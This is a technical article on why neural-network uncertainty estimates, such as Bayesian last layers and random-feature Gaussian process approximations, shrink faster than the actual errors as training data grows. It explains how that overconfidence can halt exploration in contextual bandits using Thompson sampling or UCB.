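# Overconfidence of neural-network uncertainty estimates as training data grows, and its effect on exploration

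## Stated uncertainty, actual error and the decisions that depend on them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the outputs match a collection of examples. People use networks to predict prices, diagnoses, clicks and the results of laboratory experiments. Acting on a prediction often requires knowing how wrong it might be, so engineers also compute an error bar, such as a standard deviation, an interval, or the spread across several separately trained networks. One popular method uses the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, called features, as inputs to a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a standard deviation by formula.

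These error bars shrink as training data accumulates, as they should. But if they shrink faster than the model's errors, the model becomes more overconfident even as it becomes more accurate. Any procedure that uses the error bars to choose what to try next, such as which advertisement to show or which molecule to synthesise, may then stop trying options that the model has wrongly scored as poor.

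### Two kinds of doubt

Suppose a website picks one news article for each visitor. For each visitor-article pair $x$, a model outputs a predicted reward $\mu(x)$, here the chance of a click, and a standard deviation $s(x)$, which is its stated uncertainty. The model is overconfident when $s(x)$ is smaller than the errors it actually makes.

A prediction can differ from the outcome because knowledge is limited or because the outcome is random. Suppose someone finds a slightly bent coin and doesn't know how often it lands heads. After 1,000 tosses they know the share of heads to within about 1.6 percentage points (one standard deviation), and after 100,000 tosses to within 0.16. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from limited knowledge and data can reduce it. The next toss is still about as unpredictable as the first, and that remaining randomness is aleatoric. *Extending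 Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that the dividing line depends on the model. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict a single toss better than chance, and what had counted as aleatoric would become epistemic.

If the noise in single outcomes has standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of a new outcome around the prediction is

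$$\text{variance of outcome} = s(x)^2 + \sigma^2 .$$

When a website chooses between articles, their average click rates matter, so the relevant uncertainty is the epistemic part $s(x)$. The corresponding error is the distance between $\mu(x)$ and the true average reward, which excludes the random variation in individual visitors' clicks.

### Prior, posterior and a wrong model

Bayesian methods compute $s(x)$ from a probability distribution over the model's parameters. Before any data, this distribution is called the prior. Each observation raises the weight of parameter settings that made it likely and lowers the weight of the rest, and the result is called the posterior.

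*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions, each with an unknown probability of success. The prior for each probability is uniform from 0 to 1. The learner tries the first action 1,000 times and sees 600 successes, the second 1,000 times with 400 successes, and the third only five times with two successes. The posterior for the first action then has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.015. The posterior for the third has a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.17, which is more than ten times as large.

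*Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) reviews a classical theorem about regular models fitted to many independent observations. If some setting of the parameters matches the truth, the posterior variance matches the actual variance of the estimate, so stated uncertainty and error shrink together as the data grows.

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the truth, as when an analyst fits a straight line to a curve. More data narrows the posterior around the best straight line, but the gap between that line and the curve remains. *Variational bagging* (2025) restates a theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart showing that the posterior still contracts in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ observations, but its intervals can contain the right answer, or even the best-fitting parameter, less often than they should. *Bayesian inference under model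 misspecification* (2026) rates a wrong model as more troublesome than a bad prior, because the prior's influence fades as the sample grows.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) defines it for yes-or-no events and for numerical outcomes. Events with a forecast probability of 0.8 should happen about 80% of the time, and 90% intervals should contain the numerical outcome about 90% of the time. The share of outcomes that actually fall inside their intervals is called coverage.

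For classifiers the usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $b$ by the number $n_b$ of predictions in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\bigr| .$$

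Suppose a classifier makes 600 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 480 are right, and 400 at confidence 0.6, of which 240 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

A good calibration score is compatible with a useless model. As Kuleshov and colleagues note, a forecaster that always predicts the overall average is calibrated. It just can't tell one case from another. (Their word for the missing quality is sharpness, meaning forecasts that are as narrow as possible.)

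Noise can also hide overconfidence. Suppose single outcomes vary with standard deviation 1, the model's typical error in predicting the average outcome is 0.1, and its stated epistemic uncertainty is only 0.01. If errors and noise are normally distributed, the model's 90% interval for outcomes still covers 89.8% of them, because noise accounts for nearly all of the interval's width. The model would pass a coverage check, even though a decision rule that relied on its epistemic uncertainty would be using a value ten times too small.

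### The ratio of error to stated uncertainty

Let $e(N)$ be the typical error after $N$ observations and $s(N)$ the typical stated uncertainty. The ratio $R(N) = e(N)/s(N)$ equals 1 when the two agree, and it exceeds 1 when the model is overconfident. If error falls as $N^{-a}$ and stated uncertainty as $N^{-1/2}$, then

$$R(N) \propto \frac{N^{-a}}{N^{-1/2}} = N^{1/2-a} .$$

The mean of $N$ independent readings has a standard deviation $\sqrt{N}$ times smaller than that of a single reading, which gives the exponent $-1/2$. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rate, with variance falling as $1/N$, as the classical result for models whose parameters the data can determine. The paper adds that this guarantee fails for networks with more weights than the data can determine, so for networks $-1/2$ is a reference point and the exponent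 has to be measured for each method. The exponent $a$ has no universal value either. Test loss tends to fall as a power of $N$, with an exponent that varies by task. If the loss is a squared error, $a$ is half the loss exponent for the part of the loss that more data can remove.

The table below uses an illustrative value, $a = 1/4$, for a model whose error and stated uncertainty both start at 0.1. The last column assumes normally distributed errors centred on zero.

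| Observations | Typical error | Stated uncertainty | Ratio | How often a 95% interval contains the true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 3.2 | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 10 | 16% |

As the training data grew 10,000-fold, the model's error fell tenfold but its stated uncertainty fell a hundredfold, so the model ended up ten times more overconfident than it was at the start.

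With $a = 1/2$ the ratio stays constant. With $a = 0$, as for the misspecified line that has already reached its best fit, the ratio grows as $\sqrt{N}$, a factor of 100 over the same range. The effect of this growth also depends on the starting ratio. If a model's ratio is 0.1 at 100 observations, its error bars are ten times too wide, and a tenfold increase in the ratio by a million observations would make them the right size.

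A graph of uncertainty falling with data, such as one plotted from the third column of the table, therefore shows very little by itself. Young (2026) observes in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that papers proposing new methods have presented such graphs as validation.

### Choosing actions under uncertainty

The website's problem is an instance of the contextual bandit, which Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, set out for Yahoo's front page. In each round $t$ the algorithm observes a context (the visitor and the available articles), chooses an action $a_t$, and receives a reward $r_{t,a_t}$. It learns nothing about what the other actions would have paid. Regret over $T$ rounds is the expected reward lost compared with always taking the best action $a_t^*$:

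$$R_{\text{regret}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t^*}\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t}\Bigr].$$

A greedy rule always takes the action with the highest predicted reward and ignores $s(x)$. A little bad luck can leave it stuck on a poor action. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and the learner tries each action once, getting 0 from the best action and 1 from a worse one. The worse action's average can never fall back to zero, so a rule that compares averages never tries the best action again. Russo and colleagues simulated a less extreme case, with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and a uniform prior. If the 0.7 action succeeds on its first two tries, its estimate rises above the untried actions' 0.5. Further tries bring the estimate to its correct value of 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the greedy learner keeps choosing the worst action even though its estimate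 of that action is accurate.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out in general when a greedy learner can get stuck on a suboptimal action. They define a "decoy" as a false reward model that correctly predicts the reward of the action it ranks best, even though another action is better. Playing that action never produces evidence against the decoy. When the learner's set of candidate models is finite and includes a decoy, the greedy algorithm has some positive chance of getting stuck forever, though the chance may be very small. Without a decoy, it succeeds. In contextual problems, greedy can succeed or fail. With linear rewards, sufficiently varied contexts provide the exploration that the algorithm does not do deliberately.

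A neural network that has settled on a poor action can also escape it by accident. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) tested a greedy network on a task where eating an edible mushroom gave a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gave −15 on average, and declining gave 0. The network declined every mushroom for about the first 1,000 steps, then abruptly began eating and did much better, apparently because updates from some inputs had changed its predictions for others.

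Two standard rules use the stated uncertainty to avoid the trap. Thompson sampling draws a complete model at random from the posterior, takes the action that is best under that model, observes the reward and updates the posterior. It therefore chooses each action with the posterior probability that the action is best. In the earlier example, where the three actions had been tried 1,000, 1,000 and five times, those probabilities are about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The third action is still chosen fairly often because it has barely been tried, even though its predicted reward is well below the first action's. The second is almost never chosen because it is almost certainly worse than the first.

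The upper confidence bound rule, UCB, involves no random draw. It takes

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \bigl[\mu(x_t,a) + \alpha\, s(x_t,a)\bigr],$$

the action with the highest predicted reward plus a multiple $\alpha$ of its stated uncertainty. The added term is meant to be a high-probability upper bound on the estimation error, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows what that buys. If every interval $\mu \pm \alpha s$ contains the true reward, the best action's true reward lies below its own upper bound, which in turn lies below the upper bound of the chosen action. The chosen action's true reward lies above its lower bound. So the loss in any round is at most the width of the chosen action's interval, and that width shrinks as the action accumulates tries.

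All of this depends on that condition. Li and colleagues derive a value of $\alpha$, about 2.4 for a 95% guarantee, assuming that rewards are linear in the inputs and observations are independent. A fixed $\alpha$ can compensate for a fixed amount of overconfidence, but if the ratio $R(N)$ keeps growing, it will eventually exceed any fixed $\alpha$. If $s$ goes to zero while the predictions stay wrong, Thompson sampling and UCB both become the greedy rule.

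### Right on average, wrong about one action

Calibration scores average over whatever inputs the evaluator has. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, distinguish this average calibration from calibration on each individual input. A forecaster can be calibrated on average even if its median is always too low for one group of people and always too high for another, and its average calibration is no longer guaranteed once the mix of inputs changes. They also prove that, when inputs vary continuously, no test on a finite dataset can certify that a non-random forecaster is calibrated on each input.

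A bandit algorithm makes this worse because it chooses its own data. An action it never takes contributes nothing to the ECE or to a coverage count, so the model could be very overconfident about that action and still score perfectly on the logged data. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) describes a related failure, in which a learner with an approximate posterior gets stuck on one inferior action and gathers a great deal of data about it. The approximation then closely matches the exact posterior for that data, so it looks good by the usual measure of quality even though the regret is already very high.

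More data doesn't help here either. Young's central example has two inputs. All the training data come from the first, where the labels are fair coin flips. The label at the second input equals a hidden bit that has no effect on the first. After a million observations of the first input, the uncertainty about the second label is still exactly one bit, though a single observation of the second input would remove it. If the second input stands for an untried action, the correct stated uncertainty for that action does not fall as $N$ grows. In a noisier version, a small fraction $\eta$ of the observations come from the second input, and the learner needs on the order of $1/\eta$ observations in total before its uncertainty falls appreciably. For an action that it takes once in 10,000 rounds, that is about 10,000 observations.

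## How the error bars of a Bayesian last layer shrink, and when they shrink too far

A Bayesian last layer, the method mentioned earlier, is a Bayesian linear regression on the $F$ features $\phi(x)$ that a network's last hidden layer computes for an input $x$. Only the weights of this regression get a prior and a posterior. We can calculate how fast its stated uncertainty falls from a formula, without having to measure it. The formula treats the features as fixed, but in practice the network has usually learned them from the same data, which adds further errors.

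### What goes into the formula

The linear model assumes that outcomes follow

$$y = \phi(x)^\top w + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single outcome. Suppose each weight has an independent normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix with one row of features for each of the $N$ observations, and let $\mathbf{y}$ be the list of outcomes. The posterior over the weights is then normal, with covariance $S$ and mean $m$:

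$$S = \left(\frac{\Phi^\top \Phi}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I}{\tau^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, S\, \Phi^\top \mathbf{y} .$$

At an input $x$, the prediction and its epistemic variance are

$$\mu(x) = \phi(x)^\top m, \qquad s(x)^2 = \phi(x)^\top S\, \phi(x),$$

and a new outcome there has variance $s(x)^2 + \sigma^2$. Rosso and colleagues give the same formulas for a general normal prior. They add that another observation can never raise the variance at any input. The reason is visible in $S$: each observation adds a non-negative term to the matrix inside the brackets, so its inverse can only shrink.

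The outcomes $\mathbf{y}$ appear in $m$ but not in $S$, so anyone who knows the inputs, the noise level and the prior can compute every error bar before seeing any outcomes. For example, suppose two data sets have the same inputs, but the outcomes lie along a straight line in one and zigzag in the other. A straight-line model with a fixed noise level gets identical error bars on both, even though it fits the zigzag data badly.

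Usually the analyst doesn't know $\sigma$ and has to estimate it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give the standard Bayesian method. Apart from small prior terms, the estimate of $\sigma^2$ is the average squared residual, where a residual is the gap between an outcome and its prediction. Misfit affects the error bars only through this estimate. It therefore multiplies them all by the same factor, wherever on the curve it occurs, and doesn't slow their shrinking as more data comes in.

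### Features divided by observations

How small do the error bars get? The average has an exact answer. Make the prior very wide, so that the term $I/\tau^2$ drops out and $s(x)^2 = \sigma^2 \phi(x)^\top (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1} \phi(x)$. Now average over the training inputs. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and it lets the feature vectors change places:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i^\top (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1} \phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}\Bigl[(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i \phi_i^\top\Bigr] = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}[I_F] = \frac{F}{N}.$$

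The middle step works because the sum of the $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ is $\Phi^\top\Phi$ itself, which cancels its inverse and leaves the $F \times F$ identity matrix. So

$$\text{average } s^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{F}{N}.$$

This result holds however the features are distributed, as long as $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is invertible, which requires at least $F$ observations and no redundant features. With 100 features, noise of 0.5 and 100,000 observations, the typical stated deviation is $0.5 \times \sqrt{100/100{,}000}$, or about 0.016. It would halve with four times as much data and double with four times as many features.

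The average is higher for fresh inputs. If the features are normally distributed, it is $\sigma^2 F/(N-F-1)$. With 100 features, the difference is negligible at 100,000 observations, but at 200 observations the typical deviation is about 40% larger than on the training inputs.

A deviation of 0.016 can be correct. Suppose the features are correct, meaning that some setting of the weights gives the true average outcome at every input, and suppose the noise is independent with constant variance $\sigma^2$. Least squares then gives predictions that are right on average, and their variance around the truth is $\sigma^2\phi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x)$, which is the variance the model reports. **With correct features, the $1/N$ variance is right**, and the ratio of error to stated uncertainty stays at 1 however much data arrives. The classical large-sample theorem described earlier extends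 this beyond linear regression. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves a version for models whose log-likelihood is concave in the parameters, with a similar condition on the prior. These models include logistic regression, a common last layer for predicting clicks.

The conditions on the noise matter as much as the condition on the features. Accidentally loading the same log file four times halves every error bar, even though the copies add no information. Real data can contain a milder form of this error, such as many visits by the same person that the model counts as independent. *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023) analyses whether the intervals from two independent data sets would overlap in linear regression. They overlap as often as they should when the model is correct, but the probability of overlap can be arbitrarily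 small if the model has the noise covariance wrong.

### Directions that the data never cover

An ordinary prior changes the average in an instructive way. Write $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_F$ for the eigenvalues of $\Phi^\top\Phi$. Each belongs to a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of the features, and its size shows how much of that combination the training inputs contain in total. With $\gamma = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, the same trace argument gives

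$$\text{average } s^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\, d_{\text{eff}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \gamma}.$$

The sum $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective dimension. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) follows earlier work by David MacKay in using it to count how many parameters the data have determined. A direction with $\lambda_i$ much larger than $\gamma$ adds about 1 to the count, and one with $\lambda_i$ near zero adds about 0. If a network has 1,000 features but only 60 vary much in the data, those 60 set the average error bar.

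For the weight along direction $i$, the posterior variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_i + \gamma} = \tau^2\,\frac{\gamma}{\lambda_i + \gamma}.$$

If the training inputs have no component in that direction, $\lambda_i$ is zero and the variance stays at its prior value, $\tau^2$. Maddox and colleagues prove more generally that with $n$ observations and $k$ features, at least $k-n$ directions keep their prior variance when $n$ is smaller than $k$. They also computed the effective dimension of the remaining uncertainty for a model with 200 sine and cosine features, adding 500 observations one at a time. It fell linearly at first, since each new observation determines about one more direction, and then slowly approached zero.

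The average error bar can be small while error bars at unfamiliar inputs remain very wide, provided that the features distinguish those inputs from the training data. For example, let $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$, and suppose one feature was zero in all 100,000 training inputs. A new input for which that feature is 1 has a stated deviation of at least 1, about sixty times the typical 0.016. If the other weights are already well known, a single observation of such an input would reduce the deviation to about 0.45, and 100 would reduce it to 0.05.

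The effective dimension rises as data accumulates, because every nonzero $\lambda_i$ keeps growing and eventually becomes much larger than $\gamma$. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) defines a related quantity from the information the data carry about the parameters, and finds that it tends to $d$ for a regular model with $d$ parameters. While the effective dimension is still rising, the average error bar falls a little more slowly than $1/\sqrt{N}$. Once the dimension levels off, the plain $F/N$ law applies.

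All of this assumes that the features stay fixed. Retraining the network as data arrives changes them, so weight uncertainty can rise. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026), the errors and predictive uncertainty of a graph neural network with a Bayesian output layer both shrank as its training set grew, but the posterior over its output weights widened from 0.05 with 1% of the data to 0.11 with 20%.

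### The law on industrial data

Guo and Zhu (2024), in *Uncertainty of Joint Neural Contextual Bandit*, tested the $\sqrt{F/N}$ law on a recommendation system at Meta. One network serves all the items, so the company doesn't need a separate matrix for each of millions. The network predicts a conversion rate, usually between 0 and 0.1, and a Bayesian last layer gives the stated uncertainty. The system ranks items by the UCB rule, which multiplies the uncertainty by $\alpha$. The engineers wanted to know how the uncertainty would change after launch, because their serving infrastructure makes it awkward to keep adjusting $\alpha$.

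In experiments that widened the last hidden layer from 32 to 1,024 features, the estimated uncertainty grew roughly as the square root of the number of features, which implies a factor of 5.7 over that range. The uncertainty fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the number of training examples $N$ increased.

Guo and Zhu's derivation is looser than the trace identity. They assume that all items share one average feature vector, with small random variations around it. They get the dependence on $N$ from the direction of the shared vector, which every observation informs. They get the dependence on $F$ from the other directions, but replacing the training features with their average in effect leaves those directions unobserved, so the $\sqrt{F}$ step contains no $N$. Their argument is therefore not quite consistent, but the law still holds because the trace identity gives both dependences at once.

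They then used the law to make a forecast, but got the arithmetic wrong. The model has trained on 200,000 observations, its stated uncertainty is about 0.09, and 20,000 more observations arrive each day.

| Time after launch | Observations | Uncertainty from the $1/\sqrt{N}$ law | Guo and Zhu's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 300,000 | 0.073 | 0.07 |
| 2 months | 1,400,000 | 0.034 | 0.004 |
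| 1 year | 7,500,000 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

The five-day figure is right, but the other two are far too low. At 20,000 observations a day, the uncertainty would take about 14 years to reach 0.004 and about 220 years to reach 0.001. An engineer who believed the printed figures would expect the exploration bonus to shrink 22-fold in two months and might raise $\alpha$ to compensate. Under the law, the bonus would shrink only 2.6-fold in that time.

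The experiment is limited evidence about overconfidence because it tracks the stated uncertainty, which has to follow the formula, without comparing it with the errors in the predicted conversion rates. Guo and Zhu also set the noise to 1 in their formula. If each reward is a single yes-or-no conversion with a rate of at most 0.1, the true noise is at most 0.3, so their error bars would start out more than three times wider than the model's assumptions imply. That extra width could hide a growing misfit for some time.

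### A straight line through a curve

Now let the features be wrong. Suppose the true average outcome is

$$x + 0.3x^2,$$

with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1 and noise of 0.5. The model has two features, 1 and $x$, so it can only draw straight lines. Over this range $x^2$ averages $1/3$ and is uncorrelated with $x$. The best straight line therefore replaces $0.3x^2$ with its average of 0.1, giving $x + 0.1$. At $x = 1$ the truth is 1.3 and the line predicts 1.1. However much data arrives, the error there settles at 0.2.

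The stated uncertainty keeps falling. For evenly spread inputs, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is close to a diagonal matrix with entries $N$ and $N/3$, so at $x = 1$

$$s(1)^2 = 0.25 \left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{3}{N}\right) = \frac{1}{N}, \qquad s(1) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} .$$

| Observations | Lasting error of the line at $x=1$ | Stated deviation | Error in deviations | Stated deviation if the model also had $x^2$ |
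|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 200 | 0.0015 |

As the last column shows, adding the missing feature makes the stated deviation 50% larger because the model has one more weight to estimate. But that model is correct, so its typical error equals its stated deviation. At 10,000 observations it is off by about 0.015, while the line is off by 0.2, so choosing the model with the smaller error bars would mean choosing the less accurate one.

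Estimating the noise hardly helps. The gap between the line and the curve raises the average squared residual from 0.25 to 0.258, so the noise estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.508 and every error bar widens by 1.6%. A coverage check would reveal little of the overconfidence, as in the earlier example where noise hid it. At $x = 1$, where the misfit is worst, a 95% interval for a new outcome still covers about 94% of outcomes.

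The standard correction for misspecified models adjusts an estimate's variance but not its bias. *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) gives the formula. The variance is $H^{-1}$ if the model is correct and $H^{-1}JH^{-1}$ if it is wrong, where $H$ measures the curvature of the log-likelihood and $J$ is the variance of its slope. The second form is called the "sandwich variance" because $J$ is in the middle. For the straight line at $x = 1$, the correction changes the standard deviation from $1.016/\sqrt{N}$ to $1.023/\sqrt{N}$. The corrected value accurately describes how much the fitted line would vary from one data set to the next, but it does not include the 0.2 gap between the line and the curve.

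The sandwich correction can be much larger where the noise varies a lot from input to input. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) points out that the coverage of uncorrected intervals can be arbitrarily far from the nominal level. If the model still gets the quantity of interest right, a better variance formula is the right fix. A missing feature is worse, because the posterior narrows around the wrong answer. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves, under regularity conditions, that this answer is the available model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For linear regression with known noise, that model is the best least-squares fit.

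The same reasoning shows when misfit starts to matter for larger models. Let $b^2$ be the average squared gap between the truth and the best fit that the features allow. The average squared error is then roughly $b^2 + \sigma^2F/N$, while the stated variance is only the second term, so the ratio of error to stated uncertainty is about

$$R(N) \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{N}{N^*}}, \qquad N^* = \frac{\sigma^2 F}{b^2}.$$

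With 100 features, noise of 0.5 and a typical gap of 0.05, the threshold $N^*$ is 10,000 observations. Well below that, the error bars are about right. With the same model and the same gap, the errors are 3.3 times the stated standard deviation at 100,000 observations and 10 times at a million. A gap of 0.05 would be hard to spot in the residuals, because it raises their standard deviation only from 0.5 to 0.5025.

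Adding features raises $F$ and lowers $b$, and both changes raise the threshold.

### Variance starvation

A Gaussian process is in effect a Bayesian linear regression with infinitely many features. The analyst specifies it through a kernel $\kappa(x,x')$, which gives the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common choice, the squared exponential kernel, makes nearby values move together and distant values nearly independent. After $n$ observations the posterior variance is

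$$s(x)^2 = \kappa(x,x) - \kappa_n(x)^\top (K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \kappa_n(x),$$

where $K_n$ holds the covariances among the observed inputs and $\kappa_n(x)$ holds those between $x$ and each observed input. The first term is the prior variance and the second is what the data have removed. Far from all the observations, $\kappa_n(x)$ is nearly zero, the data remove nothing, and the error bar returns to its prior width. A million observations somewhere else make no difference.

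The drawback is that inverting $K_n$ takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, so analysts often substitute a finite set of features. Random Fourier features, for instance, are cosine waves with random frequencies and offsets, chosen so that the inner products of the feature vectors approximate the kernel. The calculation is then an ordinary Bayesian linear regression, with the formulas given above.

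Wang, Gehring and colleagues (2018), in *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces*, found that this substitution can make the error bars far too small. They named the effect variance starvation and found that it becomes serious when the number of observations is close to, or larger than, the number of features. In their example, they drew a one-dimensional function from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, took observations between −10 and 0.5, and fitted them with 1,000 Fourier features. The confidence bounds were reasonable with 100 observations but had deteriorated with 1,000, and with 5,000 the variance was tiny compared with the scale of the predictions. A full Gaussian process given the same 5,000 observations had proper error bars. The approximation's predictions remained fairly good near the data, but farther away both its predictions and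 its bounds could be very bad.

The effective dimension helps explain why the error bars can shrink too far. With 100 observations and 1,000 features, at least 900 directions keep their full prior variance, which keeps the error bars wide where data is missing. With 5,000 observations, there may be no such directions left. A cosine wave also extends beyond the data, so its weight affects the prediction everywhere. Observations on the left of the graph therefore narrow the error bars on the right too.

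An idealised calculation gives a feel for the size. Scale 1,000 features so that the prior deviation is 1 at every input, set the noise to 0.5, and suppose the data cover all 1,000 directions equally. The stated variance is then

$$s(x)^2 = \frac{1}{1 + N/(F\sigma^2)}$$

at every input, near the data or far from it. The deviation is 0.22 with 5,000 observations and 0.05 with 100,000. A full Gaussian process would keep it near 1 far from the data.

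Other comparisons find the same problem but differ on when it begins. In *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020), an approximation with 2,000 Fourier features had visibly deteriorated at 1,000 observations, so having twice as many features as observations was not enough. The paper's intuitive explanation is that cosine waves efficiently describe functions that behave alike everywhere, which suits the prior, but a posterior is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) advises against using these features for posterior inference because a good approximation often needs far more features than observations. The choice of features also matters. *Trigonometric Quadrature Fourier Features for Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) compared several sets on 5,000 observations. Random frequencies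 severely underestimated the uncertainty, and of two methods that place the frequencies by a fixed rule, one did somewhat better than the other where data was sparse.

*Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Sketching* (Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues, 2019) shows algebraically which part of the variance a common approximation loses. The approximation uses inducing points, a small subset of past inputs that stands in for the full data set and supplies a short feature vector $z(x)$. The usual shortcut replaces the prior variance $\kappa(x,x)$ with $z(x)^\top z(x)$, the part that the short vector captures. Far from the inducing points, $z(x)$ is close to zero, so the stated variance is close to zero where it should be largest. Keeping the true $\kappa(x,x)$, and using the short vector only to compute how much the data reduce it, restores the missing variance. The corrected formula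 no longer corresponds to any consistent Gaussian process, but Calandriello and colleagues prove that it stays close to the exact variance when the inducing points are suitably chosen.

A Bayesian last layer with 100 features and 100,000 observations has 1,000 observations per feature, compared with five in the worst case of Wang and colleagues. That ratio alone doesn't prove that its error bars are too small. Wang and colleagues drew their test function from a full Gaussian process, so its values far from the data were nearly independent of anything observed, and a narrow error bar there was a mistake. If the true function were a combination of the 100 features at every input, data from one region would determine the weights for all regions, and the narrow error bar would be right. In both variance starvation and the example of the straight line through a curve, the calculation is correct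 for the functions that the features can express, but the true function isn't one of them.

### Right features, wrong noise

A regression can also go wrong when its features are adequate. Grünwald and van Ommen introduce the idea with coins. Suppose an analyst allows only two possibilities, a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time, and gives them equal prior probability. The actual coin is fair, so both are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, which gives odds of about a million to one for one of the two coins, and chance determines which one. After 10,000 tosses, the typical difference is about 100, which gives odds of about 10^60 to one.

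The main experiment is a linear regression in which a fair coin flip determines the type of each observation. On tails, the features are random and the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with variance 1/20. On heads, every feature is zero and the outcome is exactly zero, without noise. The analyst's models use 0 to 50 features and assume the same noise variance for every observation. They include the correct four-feature relationship, so only the assumption of constant noise is false. The noiseless points look harmless because they lie exactly on the true line.

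Standard Bayesian averaging still did badly. It favoured models with many useless features, and with up to about 100 observations its squared prediction error was about three times that of the best model. It was also overconfident, because its squared errors were larger than its posterior implied. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise constant, the same method performed very well.

Unlike in the straight-line case, more data eventually helped. The method recovered at large sample sizes with at most 50 features, but took much longer with 100. The results suggest, but do not prove, that it would never recover with an unlimited number of features. Always using all 50 features, as a Bayesian last layer does, instead of choosing between models led to the same poor start and slow recovery.

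Bayesian updating favours whatever assigned high probability to the outcomes, and an average over many models can do this better than any single model in the set. Here the real noise is zero at one point and large elsewhere. No single constant-noise model can reproduce that pattern, but a collection of overcomplicated fits that agree at that point and scatter elsewhere comes closer. The collection therefore assigns high probability to the outcomes even though its average prediction is poor. *Bernstein* reviews similar simulations, in which the posterior settles on the best mixture of the available models when the set isn't closed under mixing. Regression models with normal noise aren't closed under mixing, because a mixture of two normal distributions is generally not normal.

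Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to give the data less weight. They raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 before combining it with the prior:

$$\text{posterior} \propto \text{likelihood}^{\,\eta} \times \text{prior}.$$

This is ordinary Bayes when $\eta = 1$, and the posterior stays equal to the prior when $\eta = 0$. In linear regression, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ becomes $\eta\,\Phi^\top\Phi$, so $N$ observations count as $\eta N$. In one of their examples the chosen $\eta$ was about 0.4, which makes 100 observations count as 40 and widens the error bars by a factor of about 1.6 for a given noise estimate.

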